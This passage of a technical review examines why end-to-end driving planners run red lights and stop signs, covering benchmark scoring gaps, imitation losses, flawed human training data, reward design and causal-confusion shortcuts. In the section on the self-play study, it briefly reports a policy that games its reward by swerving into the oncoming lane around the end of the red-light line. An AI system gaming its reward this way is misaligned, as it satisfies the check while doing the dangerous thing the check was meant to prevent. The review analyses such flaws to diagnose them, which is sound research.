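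The second version of NAVSIM, the benchmark built on real recordings, multiplies the rest of the score by a term for traffic-light compliance, so a plan that runs a red light gets zero for the scene. But current systems differ little on this term. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) compares a dozen or so planners on NAVSIM's hard test set. Their traffic-light scores all lie between 97.6 and 100, while their overall scores range from 25.1 to 57.1.

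A scene without a red light counts as a pass, so these planners may obey fewer than 97% of red lights. If only one scene in ten had a red light to stop for, a score of 99 would mean that the planner ran one red light in ten. Working out how often a planner runs red lights therefore requires both the score and the share of scenes with a red light to stop for, but results tables normally leave out the share. In nuPlan, a related planning benchmark, red-light violations do not affect the score at all, as He and colleagues note.

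NAVSIM also ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed one of the same kind. This keeps a planner from losing points for errors in the data. If an attentive human appears to have run a red light, the label may be wrong, the light may have governed another lane, or an officer may have waved the car through.

But some of those humans really did break the rule. The scenes where people roll through a red light are also the ones most likely to teach an imitation-trained network to do it. The filter removes these scenes from the count, so a policy that has copied the habit appears to break fewer rules than it does. The filter also ignores how serious each violation was, so it would excuse a plan that crosses the junction at full speed because the human crept a metre over the line. For comparing planners, the filter probably does more good than harm, but someone investigating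 a violation should switch it off and look at the excluded scenes one by one.

### What 110 counted violations turned out to be

Sisask and colleagues trained driving policies by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which many copies of one policy share a simulated road. On one set of routes in CARLA, one of their policies had a red-light violation rate of 2.20, compared with 0.01 for Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. The researchers inspected 110 of the policy's violations by hand to find out what lay behind the high rate.

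About 84% of the red-light infractions, or roughly 92, involved cars that had already crossed the stop line when the light went from yellow to red. Sisask and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch between two definitions. In training, they penalised a car only if it was straddling the line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that is wholly past the line but not yet fully in the junction, like the farther car in the example above. Training therefore gave the policy no reason to avoid being in that position on a red light.

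The other 16%, or about 18 cases, were real violations. In the training simulator, a traffic light was a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. Researchers call this reward hacking. The formula at the start of this section has the same flaw if "before" refers to a line across only one lane. CARLA's test caught these dangerous cases, although it was too strict for most of the 110 cars.

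These policies used privileged state, meaning they received the exact positions of other road users, the map, and the colour of each light as a label, so none of the 110 violations can have come from a camera network misreading a light. We therefore can't apply the 84% to 16% split to camera-based cars, which have further ways to fail. The explanation for the 84% is also uncertain. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled lights and rewards in much the same way, yet it had almost no violations. A mismatch in definitions should have caused violations in both systems, so something else probably contributed.

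They also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. All 117 look the same in an infraction count. Training had treated stop lines as places to give way, so it had not taught the policy to stop at an empty junction.

### Small counts in Safe2Drive

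In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) draw a conclusion about cause from counts alone. They built 100 new CARLA routes: 75 through roadworks, 10 with pedestrians who step into the road, and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or corners. They ran two published policies on these routes without retraining. LEAD uses cameras, laser scanners and radar, while SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, uses only cameras.

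LEAD's driving score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95 on these 100 routes, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. Since the evaluator and its scoring rules stayed the same, this is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not carry over to unfamiliar scenes. But it is weak evidence about red-light violations, because LEAD ran a red light on only 3 of the routes and SimLingo on 6. If each of these routes had a single violation, red lights lowered LEAD's score by at most 0.9 points and SimLingo's by at most 1.8. Collisions, which occurred on more than 40% of routes for each model, had a much larger effect.

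Sahu and colleagues also propose a stricter score, on which LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. Most of that further drop comes from ride comfort. LEAD scores 36.88 with the added safety penalties, and multiplying that by its comfort rating of 0.321 gives 11.85.

They then sort the red-light violations by weather.

| Policy | Clear day | Foggy dusk | Stormy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAD | 3 of 34 routes | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
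| SimLingo | 4 of 34 routes | 0 of 33 | 2 of 33 |

Seven of the nine cases happened on a clear day, when the lights should be easy to see. Sahu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models detect the signal but fail to infer that it requires a stop. They acknowledge that the counts are small.

The counts are too small even to establish the pattern for either model alone. If LEAD's three violations had been spread at random over the 100 routes, all three would have been in the same kind of weather about 10% of the time. For SimLingo, at least four of the six would have been on clear days by chance, also about 10% of the time. Zero violations on 33 routes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, which is the rate LEAD had on clear days. Pooling the two models lowers the probability of seeing the pattern by chance to below 1%, but this treats the runs as independent. Both models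 drove the same routes, so one awkward junction could have led both to break a rule.

The route totals add up to 100, which suggests each route ran in only one kind of weather. The clear-day routes may have had more traffic lights, or more lights that turned red as the car arrived. Sahu and colleagues do not report how many red lights the cars met. A fairer comparison would run every route in all three conditions and divide the violations by the number of red lights the car met.

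Even a solid pattern would not show that the models detected the lights correctly. A lit signal stands out more against a dark sky than in bright sun, so a perception fault could well be worse by day. A network can also miss a light or follow the wrong one in perfect weather.

Some of the nine cases may not be failures to stop. Safe2Drive uses Bench2Drive's CARLA-based evaluator, and most of its routes lead through roadworks, where cars move slowly. A slow car can easily pass the line on green or yellow and still be short of the junction when the light turns red. This happened in most of the cases that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Watching the nine recordings would take about an hour and would show how many of the cars crossed the line on red.

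## Causes in the training data and objective

Standard training scores a plan by how closely it matches a recorded drive or by how much reward it earns, not by whether it is legal. A policy can therefore reach a low training error and still run red lights, and a network that breaks a rule may be doing what its developers trained it to do.

### The imitation loss

Imitation learning minimises an average over recorded moments, or frames:

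$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\bigl(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\bigr)$$

Here $o_i$ is the input at frame $i$, $a_i$ is what the driver did next, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the policy's output and $a_i$. For a network that outputs waypoints, $\ell$ is usually the distance to the driver's waypoints. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that outputs probabilities, so its $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the driver's actual movement. Neither loss has a term for a light's colour, a stop line or a speed limit.

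A hypothetical example shows how little ignoring red lights can affect the average waypoint error. Suppose the training set has a million frames and the network's waypoints are on average 0.30 metres from the driver's. In 1,000 of these frames, the car is moving at 12 m/s with no car in front, and the driver is about to brake at 3 m/s² for a red light. A plan that stays at 12 m/s would put the car $1.5t^2$ metres too far ahead after $t$ seconds, for an average error of 5.7 metres over six evenly spaced waypoints in three seconds. Averaged over the whole training set, errors of this size in those 1,000 frames contribute only about 0.006 metres.

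Now suppose the policy ignores the light in 300 of the 1,000 frames. The average loss becomes

$$\frac{999{,}700 \times 0.30 + 300 \times 5.7}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.3016$$

The policy gets 30% of its red-light decisions wrong, but these errors raise its loss by only about 0.5%. Training could lower the loss almost twice as much by moving every plan three millimetres closer to the driver's.

The size of this effect depends on $\ell$. If the developers square the errors, the same 300 frames raise the average by about 18%, because squaring magnifies large errors. Once developers have found such frames, they can also give them more weight or report the loss on them separately.

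### Drivers who break the rules themselves

Human drivers also break traffic rules, and recordings of their driving become the training target. Tang and colleagues found speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) compared four datasets. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked the human driver in every NAVSIM training scene. *SinD 2.0* (2026) measured violations at junctions in several Chinese cities.

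| Data | Behaviour | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan training set (Kurenkov and colleagues) | Faster than 14 m/s | 1.32% of road users |
| Argoverse 2 training set (Kurenkov and colleagues) | Faster than 14 m/s | 6.32% of road users |
| nuPlan training set (Kurenkov and colleagues) | Crossed a solid line | 0.88% of road users |
| NAVSIM training set (Guo and colleagues) | Failed the traffic-light check | 2,156 of 103,288 scenes (2.1%) |
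| Worst junction for red lights, in Chongqing (*SinD 2.0*) | Motor vehicle ran a red light | 18.06% |

The two speeding figures for nuPlan differ partly because Kurenkov and colleagues applied a threshold of about 50 km/h whatever the posted limit. They also counted individual road users, while Tang and colleagues counted scenes.

The red-light figures are probably too high. In 1,057 of the 2,156 NAVSIM scenes, the human driver and all 16,384 candidate plans failed the check. Some of those candidates presumably brake hard, so the driver may have had no way to comply. The car could already have been over the line, or the light's label could be wrong. Faulty labels inflate such counts. When *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) corrected and filled in light states, the apparent rate of red-light running fell under every definition tested.

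Whether a network copies a habit depends on how common the habit is and on the loss. Suppose a share $p$ of drivers roll through a certain kind of stop sign, and a network gives rolling the probability $q$. Its expected logarithmic loss is

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. A perfectly trained network that samples its plans will therefore roll as often as the drivers did. A network that outputs one path and minimises absolute distance will tend to copy the median driver instead. It should stop properly if 5% of drivers roll, and roll every time if 60% do. So a network of this kind should pick up speeding and rolling stops more easily than red-light running, which is rare at most junctions.

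Tang and colleagues show a nuPlan scene in which the human driver speeds, and two planners trained by imitation, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, also speed. This is direct evidence that such planners can copy human violations, but one selected scene doesn't show how often they do.

Human violations can also corrupt the labels of a policy that scores candidate plans. Guo and colleagues found that the program that writes training labels for one such policy, GTRS, applies NAVSIM's filter, which excuses any violation the human also committed. If the human ran a red light, the program labels all 16,384 candidates as obeying it. The filter erased a distinction between good and bad plans in 10.9% of training scenes, mostly for lane keeping. In a typical held-out scene where the human strayed from the lane, the trained network ranked a lane-keeping plan above a failing one about 71% of the time, compared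 with 98% in similar scenes where the human stayed in the lane.

Guo and colleagues then restored the true labels and trained the network for another 300 steps. Lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points in the scenes where the human had failed a check, but successive plans became less consistent. Traffic-light compliance did not measurably change. The experiment is good evidence that these labels affect lane keeping, but not that they cause red-light violations.

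*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in Waymo's data often deviate from the speed limit, and argued that automated cars need to know about such behaviour to drive more flexibly. A developer who agrees may deliberately leave speeding in the training data.

### Tesla's programmed rolling stop

The rolling stop that Tesla recalled in 2022 followed written conditions, although it looked like a human habit. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

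Tesla released its rolling-stop function in October 2020. On 20 January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, it decided to disable the function. Tesla knew of no crashes related to it. Claims Journal (2022) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying "there were no safety issues".

This behaviour is easy to recognise because its conditions are written down. The function should never activate on a road with a 35 mph limit, even if the junction is empty. A habit learned from people should vary more gradually, because human drivers have no such exact threshold.

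Incomplete stops continued after Tesla switched the function off. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles a year later, and that the recall notice again mentioned cars not coming to a complete stop. Tesla had not yet moved city driving to an end-to-end network, so removing one known cause left others even in software with more written rules.

### Signs and signals that are rare in the data

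Traffic lights and signs are common as a group. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59.1% of the training scenes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, contain at least one. But many of these scenes require no special response, because the light is green or the sign applies to another road.

A particular type of sign can still be so rare that it appears in only ten of a million frames, perhaps all from one drive past a single sign. The network could fit those ten frames by learning to recognize the street instead of the sign.

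Traffic lights and signs take up only a small part of the image. Zhang and colleagues explain that training signals from roads, buildings and vehicles can outweigh the signal from these few small objects. Most public datasets also lack structured labels for them, so developers can't easily correct the imbalance.

Zhang and colleagues added such labels and trained six existing planners to locate and classify lights and signs as an extra task, and all six improved. For Orion, a vision-language-action model, the average distance from the human path in nuScenes fell from 0.34 to 0.29 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.37% to 0.27%. This supports the idea that the planners had been learning too little about lights and signs. But neither measure includes red-light violations, and a planner can get closer to the human path for reasons unrelated to traffic rules.

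### Rules that differ from the training region

A policy may also break the law where it drives because it learned to follow the law where its data was collected. Driving data from much of the United States includes many legal right turns on red, which German law allows only at a green-arrow sign. A network with no input for the country has to infer it from the images, and the imitation loss provides no signal that the law has changed.

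Yellow lights cause a similar conflict, because a network could break Chinese law by copying American drivers who lawfully enter on yellow. *No driver, No Regulation* (2022) checked about 20 minutes of traffic at a Chinese junction against Chinese law and reported that every violation it counted was a car crossing on yellow. It also shows one car crossing on red, so the classification may not be exact.

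Local habits vary within a country too. *SinD 2.0* found that 52.86% of motor vehicles crossed a solid line before the stop line at one junction in Chongqing, compared with 20.98% in Tianjin. A policy trained mainly on the Chongqing data would learn a different habit from one trained on the Tianjin data.

A policy can learn a local rule through reinforcement learning without any human data. Sisask and colleagues treated stop lines as places to give way because their map of Tartu, Estonia, does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there. This choice probably explains most of their self-play policies' stop-sign violations in CARLA.

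### Objectives that reward progress more than compliance

When developers train with rewards or scores, a rule matters only if they include it. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) gives the score that the first version of NAVSIM assigns to a plan:

$$J = s_{\text{NC}}\, s_{\text{DAC}}\, \frac{5 s_{\text{EP}} + 5 s_{\text{TTC}} + 2 s_{\text{C}}}{12}$$

The terms stand for avoiding collisions (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). Each ranges from 0 to 1, and none concerns traffic lights.

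Suppose a car reaches a red light at an empty junction. In NAVSIM's first version, a plan that runs the light safely can score 1 on every term, for a total of 1. If stopping halves the progress term, the plan that stops scores $(2.5+5+2)/12 = 0.79$. The gap varies because NAVSIM measures progress against a reference planner. The second version adds a traffic-light term that removes the incentive to run the light.

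Developers also leave traffic rules out of the training objective because a benchmark does not score them. *CaRL* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning planner trained without red-light or stop-sign penalties in nuPlan, partly because the nuPlan score does not count these violations and partly because the penalties are hard to implement there.

The reward in *DriveZero* has a similar gap, because it includes no penalty for running a red light. Xiaomi's researchers used this reward to train a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning, then trained a camera network to reproduce the teacher's plans. The teacher loses reward for collisions and for leaving the road, and gains 0.5 for reaching a goal point. It also gets smaller rewards for good lane position, comfort, distance to other vehicles and keeping to the speed limit.

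In this training, a reward loses 1% of its value for every 0.2 seconds of delay. Waiting ten seconds at a red light therefore lowers the value of reaching the goal from 0.50 to $0.5 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 0.30$. If the junction is empty, the teacher gets a higher discounted reward by driving through the red light.

The teacher may still learn to stop at most red lights, because running them risks a collision with cross traffic. But it would not learn from this that it must also stop when nobody is coming.

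### DriveZero's red-light experiments

DriveZero tested the input and the reward separately, in a smaller training setup than the one used for its final teacher. It first gave the policy the state of each light (red, yellow, green or unknown). It then compared a policy with this input to one also trained with a red-light objective. The table shows how each addition changed the nuPlan score, which runs from 0 to 100.

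| nuPlan test | Light state added | Red-light reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed traffic | +1.41 | −1.21 |
| Val14, reactive traffic | +0.43 | −1.84 |
| Test14-hard, replayed traffic | +1.86 | −3.14 |
| Test14-hard, reactive traffic | +0.29 | −2.69 |
| Test14-random, replayed traffic | +1.73 | −1.43 |
| Test14-random, reactive traffic | +1.65 | −1.30 |

The red-light reward cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six scores fell. Because nuPlan's aggregate score does not include red-light violations, a developer who chose between these two policies by score alone would have picked the one that runs more red lights.

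It is less clear why the scores fell. Stopping for red lights should reduce measured progress only slightly, because nuPlan measures progress relative to the human driver, and the violation rate covers only scenes where that driver obeyed the light. The new reward may have made the policy too cautious elsewhere, or the difference may be partly chance. Two policies that both had the light input and no red-light reward, one from each experiment, scored 88.35 and 84.85 on the same Test14-hard test, a larger gap than any drop in the table. The scores fell in all six tests, but the same two policies produced all six comparisons, so they are not independent evidence.

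Both experiments used the teacher, which receives privileged state, including a label for the light's colour. They show that a policy can run a red light even when its input labels the light as red, and that changing the objective can make this less common. They do not show how often a camera network runs red lights, or how much a red-light reward would help a network that fails to detect them.

### Would more data and better rewards solve this?

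Many developers would say these are ordinary gaps in training that more data and better rewards can close. *Plan-R1* supports the part about rewards. Tang and colleagues trained a planner by imitation, then fine-tuned it with rewards for avoiding collisions, obeying the speed limit and other goals. Its speed-limit score rose from 96.57 to 99.45 out of 100. Its overall score with reactive traffic rose by 7.23 points, while doubling the size of the imitation-only network added only 2.13. The planner received structured information about the road, so it did not have to read signs from images.

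A reward that includes the right terms can still fail. Tang and colleagues first used GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of plans for each scene, subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Speed compliance rose, but the collision-avoidance score fell from 94.83 to 93.87.

Suppose four plans for a scene earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1 because the first one crashes. After GRPO normalizes the rewards within the group, the crash counts as −1.73. In another scene, the rewards are 0.98, 1, 1 and 1 because the first plan is slightly uncomfortable, and that plan also counts as −1.73. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so small differences in comfort outweighed the rare crashes.

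Tang and colleagues fixed this by dividing by the same constant in every scene. In the example, the crash then counts 50 times as much as the discomfort. The collision-avoidance score rose to 97.32. A rare red-light violation could be underweighted in the same way, though their experiments did not test this.

Rewards for obeying rules can also conflict with imitation. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives a plan −1 for each rule it breaks and +1 for each it satisfies, then subtracts a penalty for deviating from the expert. If the expert rolled through a stop sign, copying the expert scores −1, and stopping scores +1 minus the penalty. With one active rule and no other weights, stopping scores higher only if the penalty is below 2. A rule has no effect on the reward unless it is written into the evaluator.

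New recordings help with rare signs if they contain those signs, and with local rules if they come from places where those rules apply. But more recordings of the same drivers will contain the same habits at the same rate. Filtering out bad driving helps only if the filter checks the relevant rule. Guo and colleagues note that NAVSIM describes screening its training scenes by the human driver's score, but that score included neither traffic lights nor lane keeping.

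DriveZero gives one example of extra training data raising a planner's overall score without improving its compliance with traffic lights. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes raised the camera planner's overall score on NAVSIM's hard test set from 51.5 to 57.1. Its traffic-light score fell from 99.8 to 99.3 in the test's first stage and from 98.6 to 98.4 in the second. These drops are small and could be chance.

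### Signs that training is the cause

The pattern of violations can point to a cause in the data or objective, and a developer can then check the training material.

| Possible cause | Sign in the drives | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied human habit | The car rolls or speeds much as local drivers do | How many recorded drivers did the same in similar scenes |
| Rare sign or signal | Failures involve one type of sign, even in clear view | How many different places with that sign are in the data |
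| Local rule | The behaviour is legal where the data came from | Whether the violation rate changes with the region |
| Reward for progress | The car breaks the rule when this saves time and nobody is in the way | Whether the loss, reward or score used to pick the final network includes the rule |

None of these symptoms proves the cause. A car that rolls through an empty junction could be copying human drivers or maximising progress, and a car that misses an unusual road sign could have a camera problem. Failures that come and go with glare or distance are more likely to be perception problems.

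How long the light had been red when the car ran it can also help identify the cause. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that most red-light violations in its CARLA tests happened when the light had been red for a while, which is evidence against a habit of hurrying through as the light changes. MILE and LMDrive ran up to 1.71 and 2.89 red lights per kilometre, respectively, while Transfuser never exceeded 0.21. All of them had learned from automated drivers in the simulator, so human habits can't explain the difference.

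A developer can also run the policy on training scenes where the driver stopped for a red light with no car ahead. If the policy runs the light in these scenes, the developer should check how much weight such examples had in the loss. If it stops in these scenes but runs red lights at new junctions, the data may cover too few places, or the policy may have learned to stop for something other than the light.

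## Reliance on the wrong cues

A driving policy can stop at nearly every red light in its training data without using the light. The car ahead usually stops too, and for most of the approach the policy's own car is already slowing down. Both cues predict what the human driver does next, and the imitation loss rewards a correct prediction regardless of which cue it relies on.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration, a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well. The network that receives the full images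 has learned to brake when the indicator is on. On the road, the indicator comes on only after the car brakes, so this network never starts braking.

The network with more information drives worse, and de Haan and colleagues treat this as the sign of causal confusion. They reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored lower when it played.

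In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that received the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in distance is the clearer result.

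### Observing a cue and changing it

The mistake is to confuse two probabilities. $P(A \mid X)$ is how often the driver takes action $A$ when cue $X$ appears in the recordings, and $P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$ is how often the driver would take it if someone set the cue by hand. Drivers are almost always braking when the dashboard indicator is on, but switching the indicator on would not make them brake.

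The same difference appears at traffic lights. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 approaches to a red light and 1,000 to a green one. In 970 of the red-light approaches, a car ahead is stopping, and in the other 30 the human driver arrives first. No car stops ahead at the green lights. The human driver always stops on red and drives through on green.

When no car is stopping ahead, the human in these recordings rarely stops:

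$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{no car stopping}) = \frac{30}{30 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.03$$

Now take the stopping car out of every scene and leave the lights as they were. The human still stops at all 1,000 red lights:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no car stopping})) = \frac{1{,}000}{2{,}000} = 0.50$$

A policy that copies the car ahead drives on whenever no car ahead is stopping. It matches the human driver at 1,970 of the 2,000 approaches, or 98.5%. The table compares its accuracy at red lights with that of a policy that uses the light but misreads 5% of red lights.

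| Red-light approaches | Copies the car ahead | Reads the light, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded, 3% with no car ahead | 97% | 95% |
| Only those where the car arrives first | 0% | 95% |
| Quiet roads, 60% with no car ahead | 40% | 95% |

A developer who compared the two on recordings would choose the policy that runs every red light it reaches first.

### A stopped car that stays stopped

In recorded driving, a car that is standing still in one frame is nearly always standing still in the next. A network that receives the car's speed as input can learn to apply no throttle at zero speed, and then fail to set off when the light turns green. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, called this the inertia problem and measured it in the CARLA simulator. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still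 for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

One study trained the same network on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of runs that failed through inertia, where the car stops and doesn't start again, rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the network drove best after only 10 hours. The demonstrations came from an automated driver that always obeyed the rules, so bad examples can't explain this. But the demonstrations all came from one small simulated town, and the extra hours added few new kinds of situation.

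Chance also affects what a network learns. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop and run out of time, even when there was no danger. An investigator who finds a shortcut in one trained network can't assume that a retrained copy has it too.

Inertia is dangerous at a red light when the car is already moving, because the policy keeps it moving. In a stopped car, the same habit can hold up traffic at a green light, but it doesn't make the car run a red. Inertia can't explain the Teslas that reportedly stopped at a red light and then set off before it changed, because it would have kept them stopped.

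### Repeating the last action

A network can learn this habit without a speed input, because it can infer what the car was just doing from two successive camera frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and leaves when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the moment the driver switches from brake to throttle. If the recording has 200 frames of waiting and 100 of driving, the policy is right in 299 of 300 frames, or 99.7%, but when it controls the car, it keeps repeating its own braking and never leaves the light.

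A policy that repeats the driver's previous action would match a recording of a driver stopping at a red light almost perfectly. It would be wrong only in the frame where the driver first brakes. But when controlling the car itself, it would never start braking and would drive through the light.

Wen and colleagues looked for this habit of repeating earlier actions in six simulated robots. They trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine, first for the expert and then for the policy that imitated it. The imitator was more predictable than the expert for all six robots. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move. Across the six robots, the more predictable the actions had become, the worse the robot tended to perform. This is good evidence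 that imitation can exaggerate repetition, although none of the six tasks was driving.

### Plans driven by ego status

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that several leading planners barely needed their cameras to score well on nuScenes. They tested VAD, a camera-based planner that also receives the car's speed and other ego status, by changing one input at a time and measuring how far its plans were from the path the human driver took.

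| Change to VAD's input | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Reported speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m |

With blank images, VAD's object detection score fell to zero, but its plans hardly changed. A small network that used only ego status and a route command, without cameras, had an average planning error of 0.35 metres. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the nuScenes dataset, because the car drives roughly straight ahead in 73.9% of it.

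The blank-camera result is the stronger evidence here, because a plan should not stay largely the same when every image is removed. A change in the reported speed should change the plan, since a car at half the speed covers half the distance in the same time.

The route command, a separate input, may have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues show a scene in which VAD, given the command "go straight", plans to move forward at a red light. Their version, with added training on lights and signs, stops in comparable scenes. The examples are hand-picked, and VAD could equally have planned to move because it missed the light.

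Newer models still have the problem. Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead. The distance the model planned to travel had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object. This evidence is limited because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none of the scenes required the car to brake.

The simulated test is more convincing. The only difference between its two runs was whether a vehicle ahead kept driving or stopped. In 24 scenes, Alpamayo's car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the other run, but still hit the vehicle in 13 of the 24.

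Senna, a model that makes its driving decisions in words, decided to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle in the way, though it often mentioned the vehicle in its output. Changing the speed it received did change how often it braked.

Vision-language models also rely on the speed they are given for their own car. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of these models in driving scenes, reports that a false value for that speed pushed their answers about speed below a random baseline. This is partly expected, because one question was how fast the car was going. More worryingly, when the models estimated another vehicle's speed, their answers tracked their own car's speed more closely than the other vehicle's.

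Besides ego status, policies can rely on other irrelevant cues or give some cues too much weight. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) found that changing to night-style lighting moved every tested policy's plan further than removing a pedestrian did.

### Stopping for the car ahead

Copying the car ahead is harder to detect than the other habits, because a good driver also stops for a stopped car. A policy that copies the car ahead behaves differently from a good driver only when the light is red and the car ahead keeps moving.

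| Light | Car ahead | Policy that uses light and traffic | Policy that copies the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Stopped | Stops | Stops |
| Red | None | Stops | Drives on |
| Green | Stopped | Stops | Stops |
| Green | None | Drives on | Drives on |

*CausalDriveBench* sets rules for writing test questions about driving behavior that has more than one cause. If a red light and a stopped car both keep the policy's car stopped, removing only one of them should not make it move. Question writers who overlook the second cause get the answer wrong about half the time.

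Turning a light green also changes what other cars should do. A lead car waiting for that light should drive off, while a car in the next lane that obeys a different signal should stay. If a tester changes the light but leaves the lead car standing, even a good policy will remain stopped, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it ignores lights.

There is less evidence that policies stop at red lights only because the car ahead stopped than that they rely on ego status, although researchers have found a feature inside one planner that tracks the lead car. Alpamayo's collisions count against this as a general explanation, because a policy that followed the lead car in this way would at least have to respond reliably to stopped cars, and Alpamayo did not.

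### The dispute over the explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute these failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives, and the policy's own actions produce much of it. For example, a policy that has learned to repeat its last action may brake once by mistake, then brake again because it just braked. The expert never made that mistake, so the recordings don't show how to recover from it.

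De Haan and colleagues say that the previous state and action are confounders because they influence both the network's current input and the expert's current action. Spencer and colleagues mainly object to calling these variables confounders, because the network can observe them in the experiments and so nothing is hidden. Once the network accounts for every relevant variable, observing a situation gives the same answer as creating it by intervention.

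In the traffic-light example, the light is visible in the camera image. In all 30 recorded approaches to a red light with no car ahead, the human stopped, exactly as after an intervention. The data therefore included the correct behavior, but the policy that copies the lead car failed to learn it from those 30 examples.

More data should have different effects under the two explanations. On the covariate-shift view, plain imitation will eventually find the right policy if the data cover every situation and the network is flexible enough to represent the expert's behavior. If the network isn't flexible enough, some error will remain however much data it gets, and recordings of the expert can't teach the policy how to handle situations the expert never enters.

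On the causal-confusion view, recordings alone often can't distinguish a cause from things that merely occur alongside it, so finding the cause requires an intervention. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, networks that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match networks that didn't, or never matched them. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments of this kind with stronger optimisation and different networks, and report reasonable results from plain imitation, which weakens de Haan and colleagues' evidence.

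Codevilla and colleagues found that inertia grew with more data. Their data came from a single town and became larger without becoming much more varied, so the condition about covering every situation did not hold. Although the finding seems to favour causal confusion, it shows only that more of the same data may not help, which both sides could accept.

With ten times as many recordings, the traffic-light example would include 300 first arrivals instead of 30. The policy that copies the lead car would still score 97%, so the average loss would be no better at revealing the problem. But the network would have 300 different scenes from which to learn about the light. If every recording came from dense traffic and the human never arrived first, ten times as many recordings would not help the network learn this.

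Both sides agree that causes the network can't see are a problem. For example, a human driver might see a red light past the edge of a lorry when the camera could not. Spencer and colleagues concede that such a hidden cause would produce bad driving even with unlimited data.

I would not read the dispute as a choice between two rival diagnoses of a particular crash.

Under either explanation, an investigator should count the training examples that have a red light and no car ahead, and check whether the light is visible in them.

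### When the shortcut is the exact solution

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that more data can't remove the shortcut in one robotics case. A large model with fixed weights proposes an action $a_b$ for a robot arm. When a human operator takes over and performs $a_h$ instead, a small network learns the correction $\Delta = a_h - a_b$. The robot then carries out the sum of the proposal and the correction.

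It seems natural to show the small network the action it has to correct. But $a_b$ is part of the training target, so the network can copy it with the sign reversed and cancel the large model's proposal:

$$a_b + \Delta = a_b + (a_h - a_b) = a_h$$

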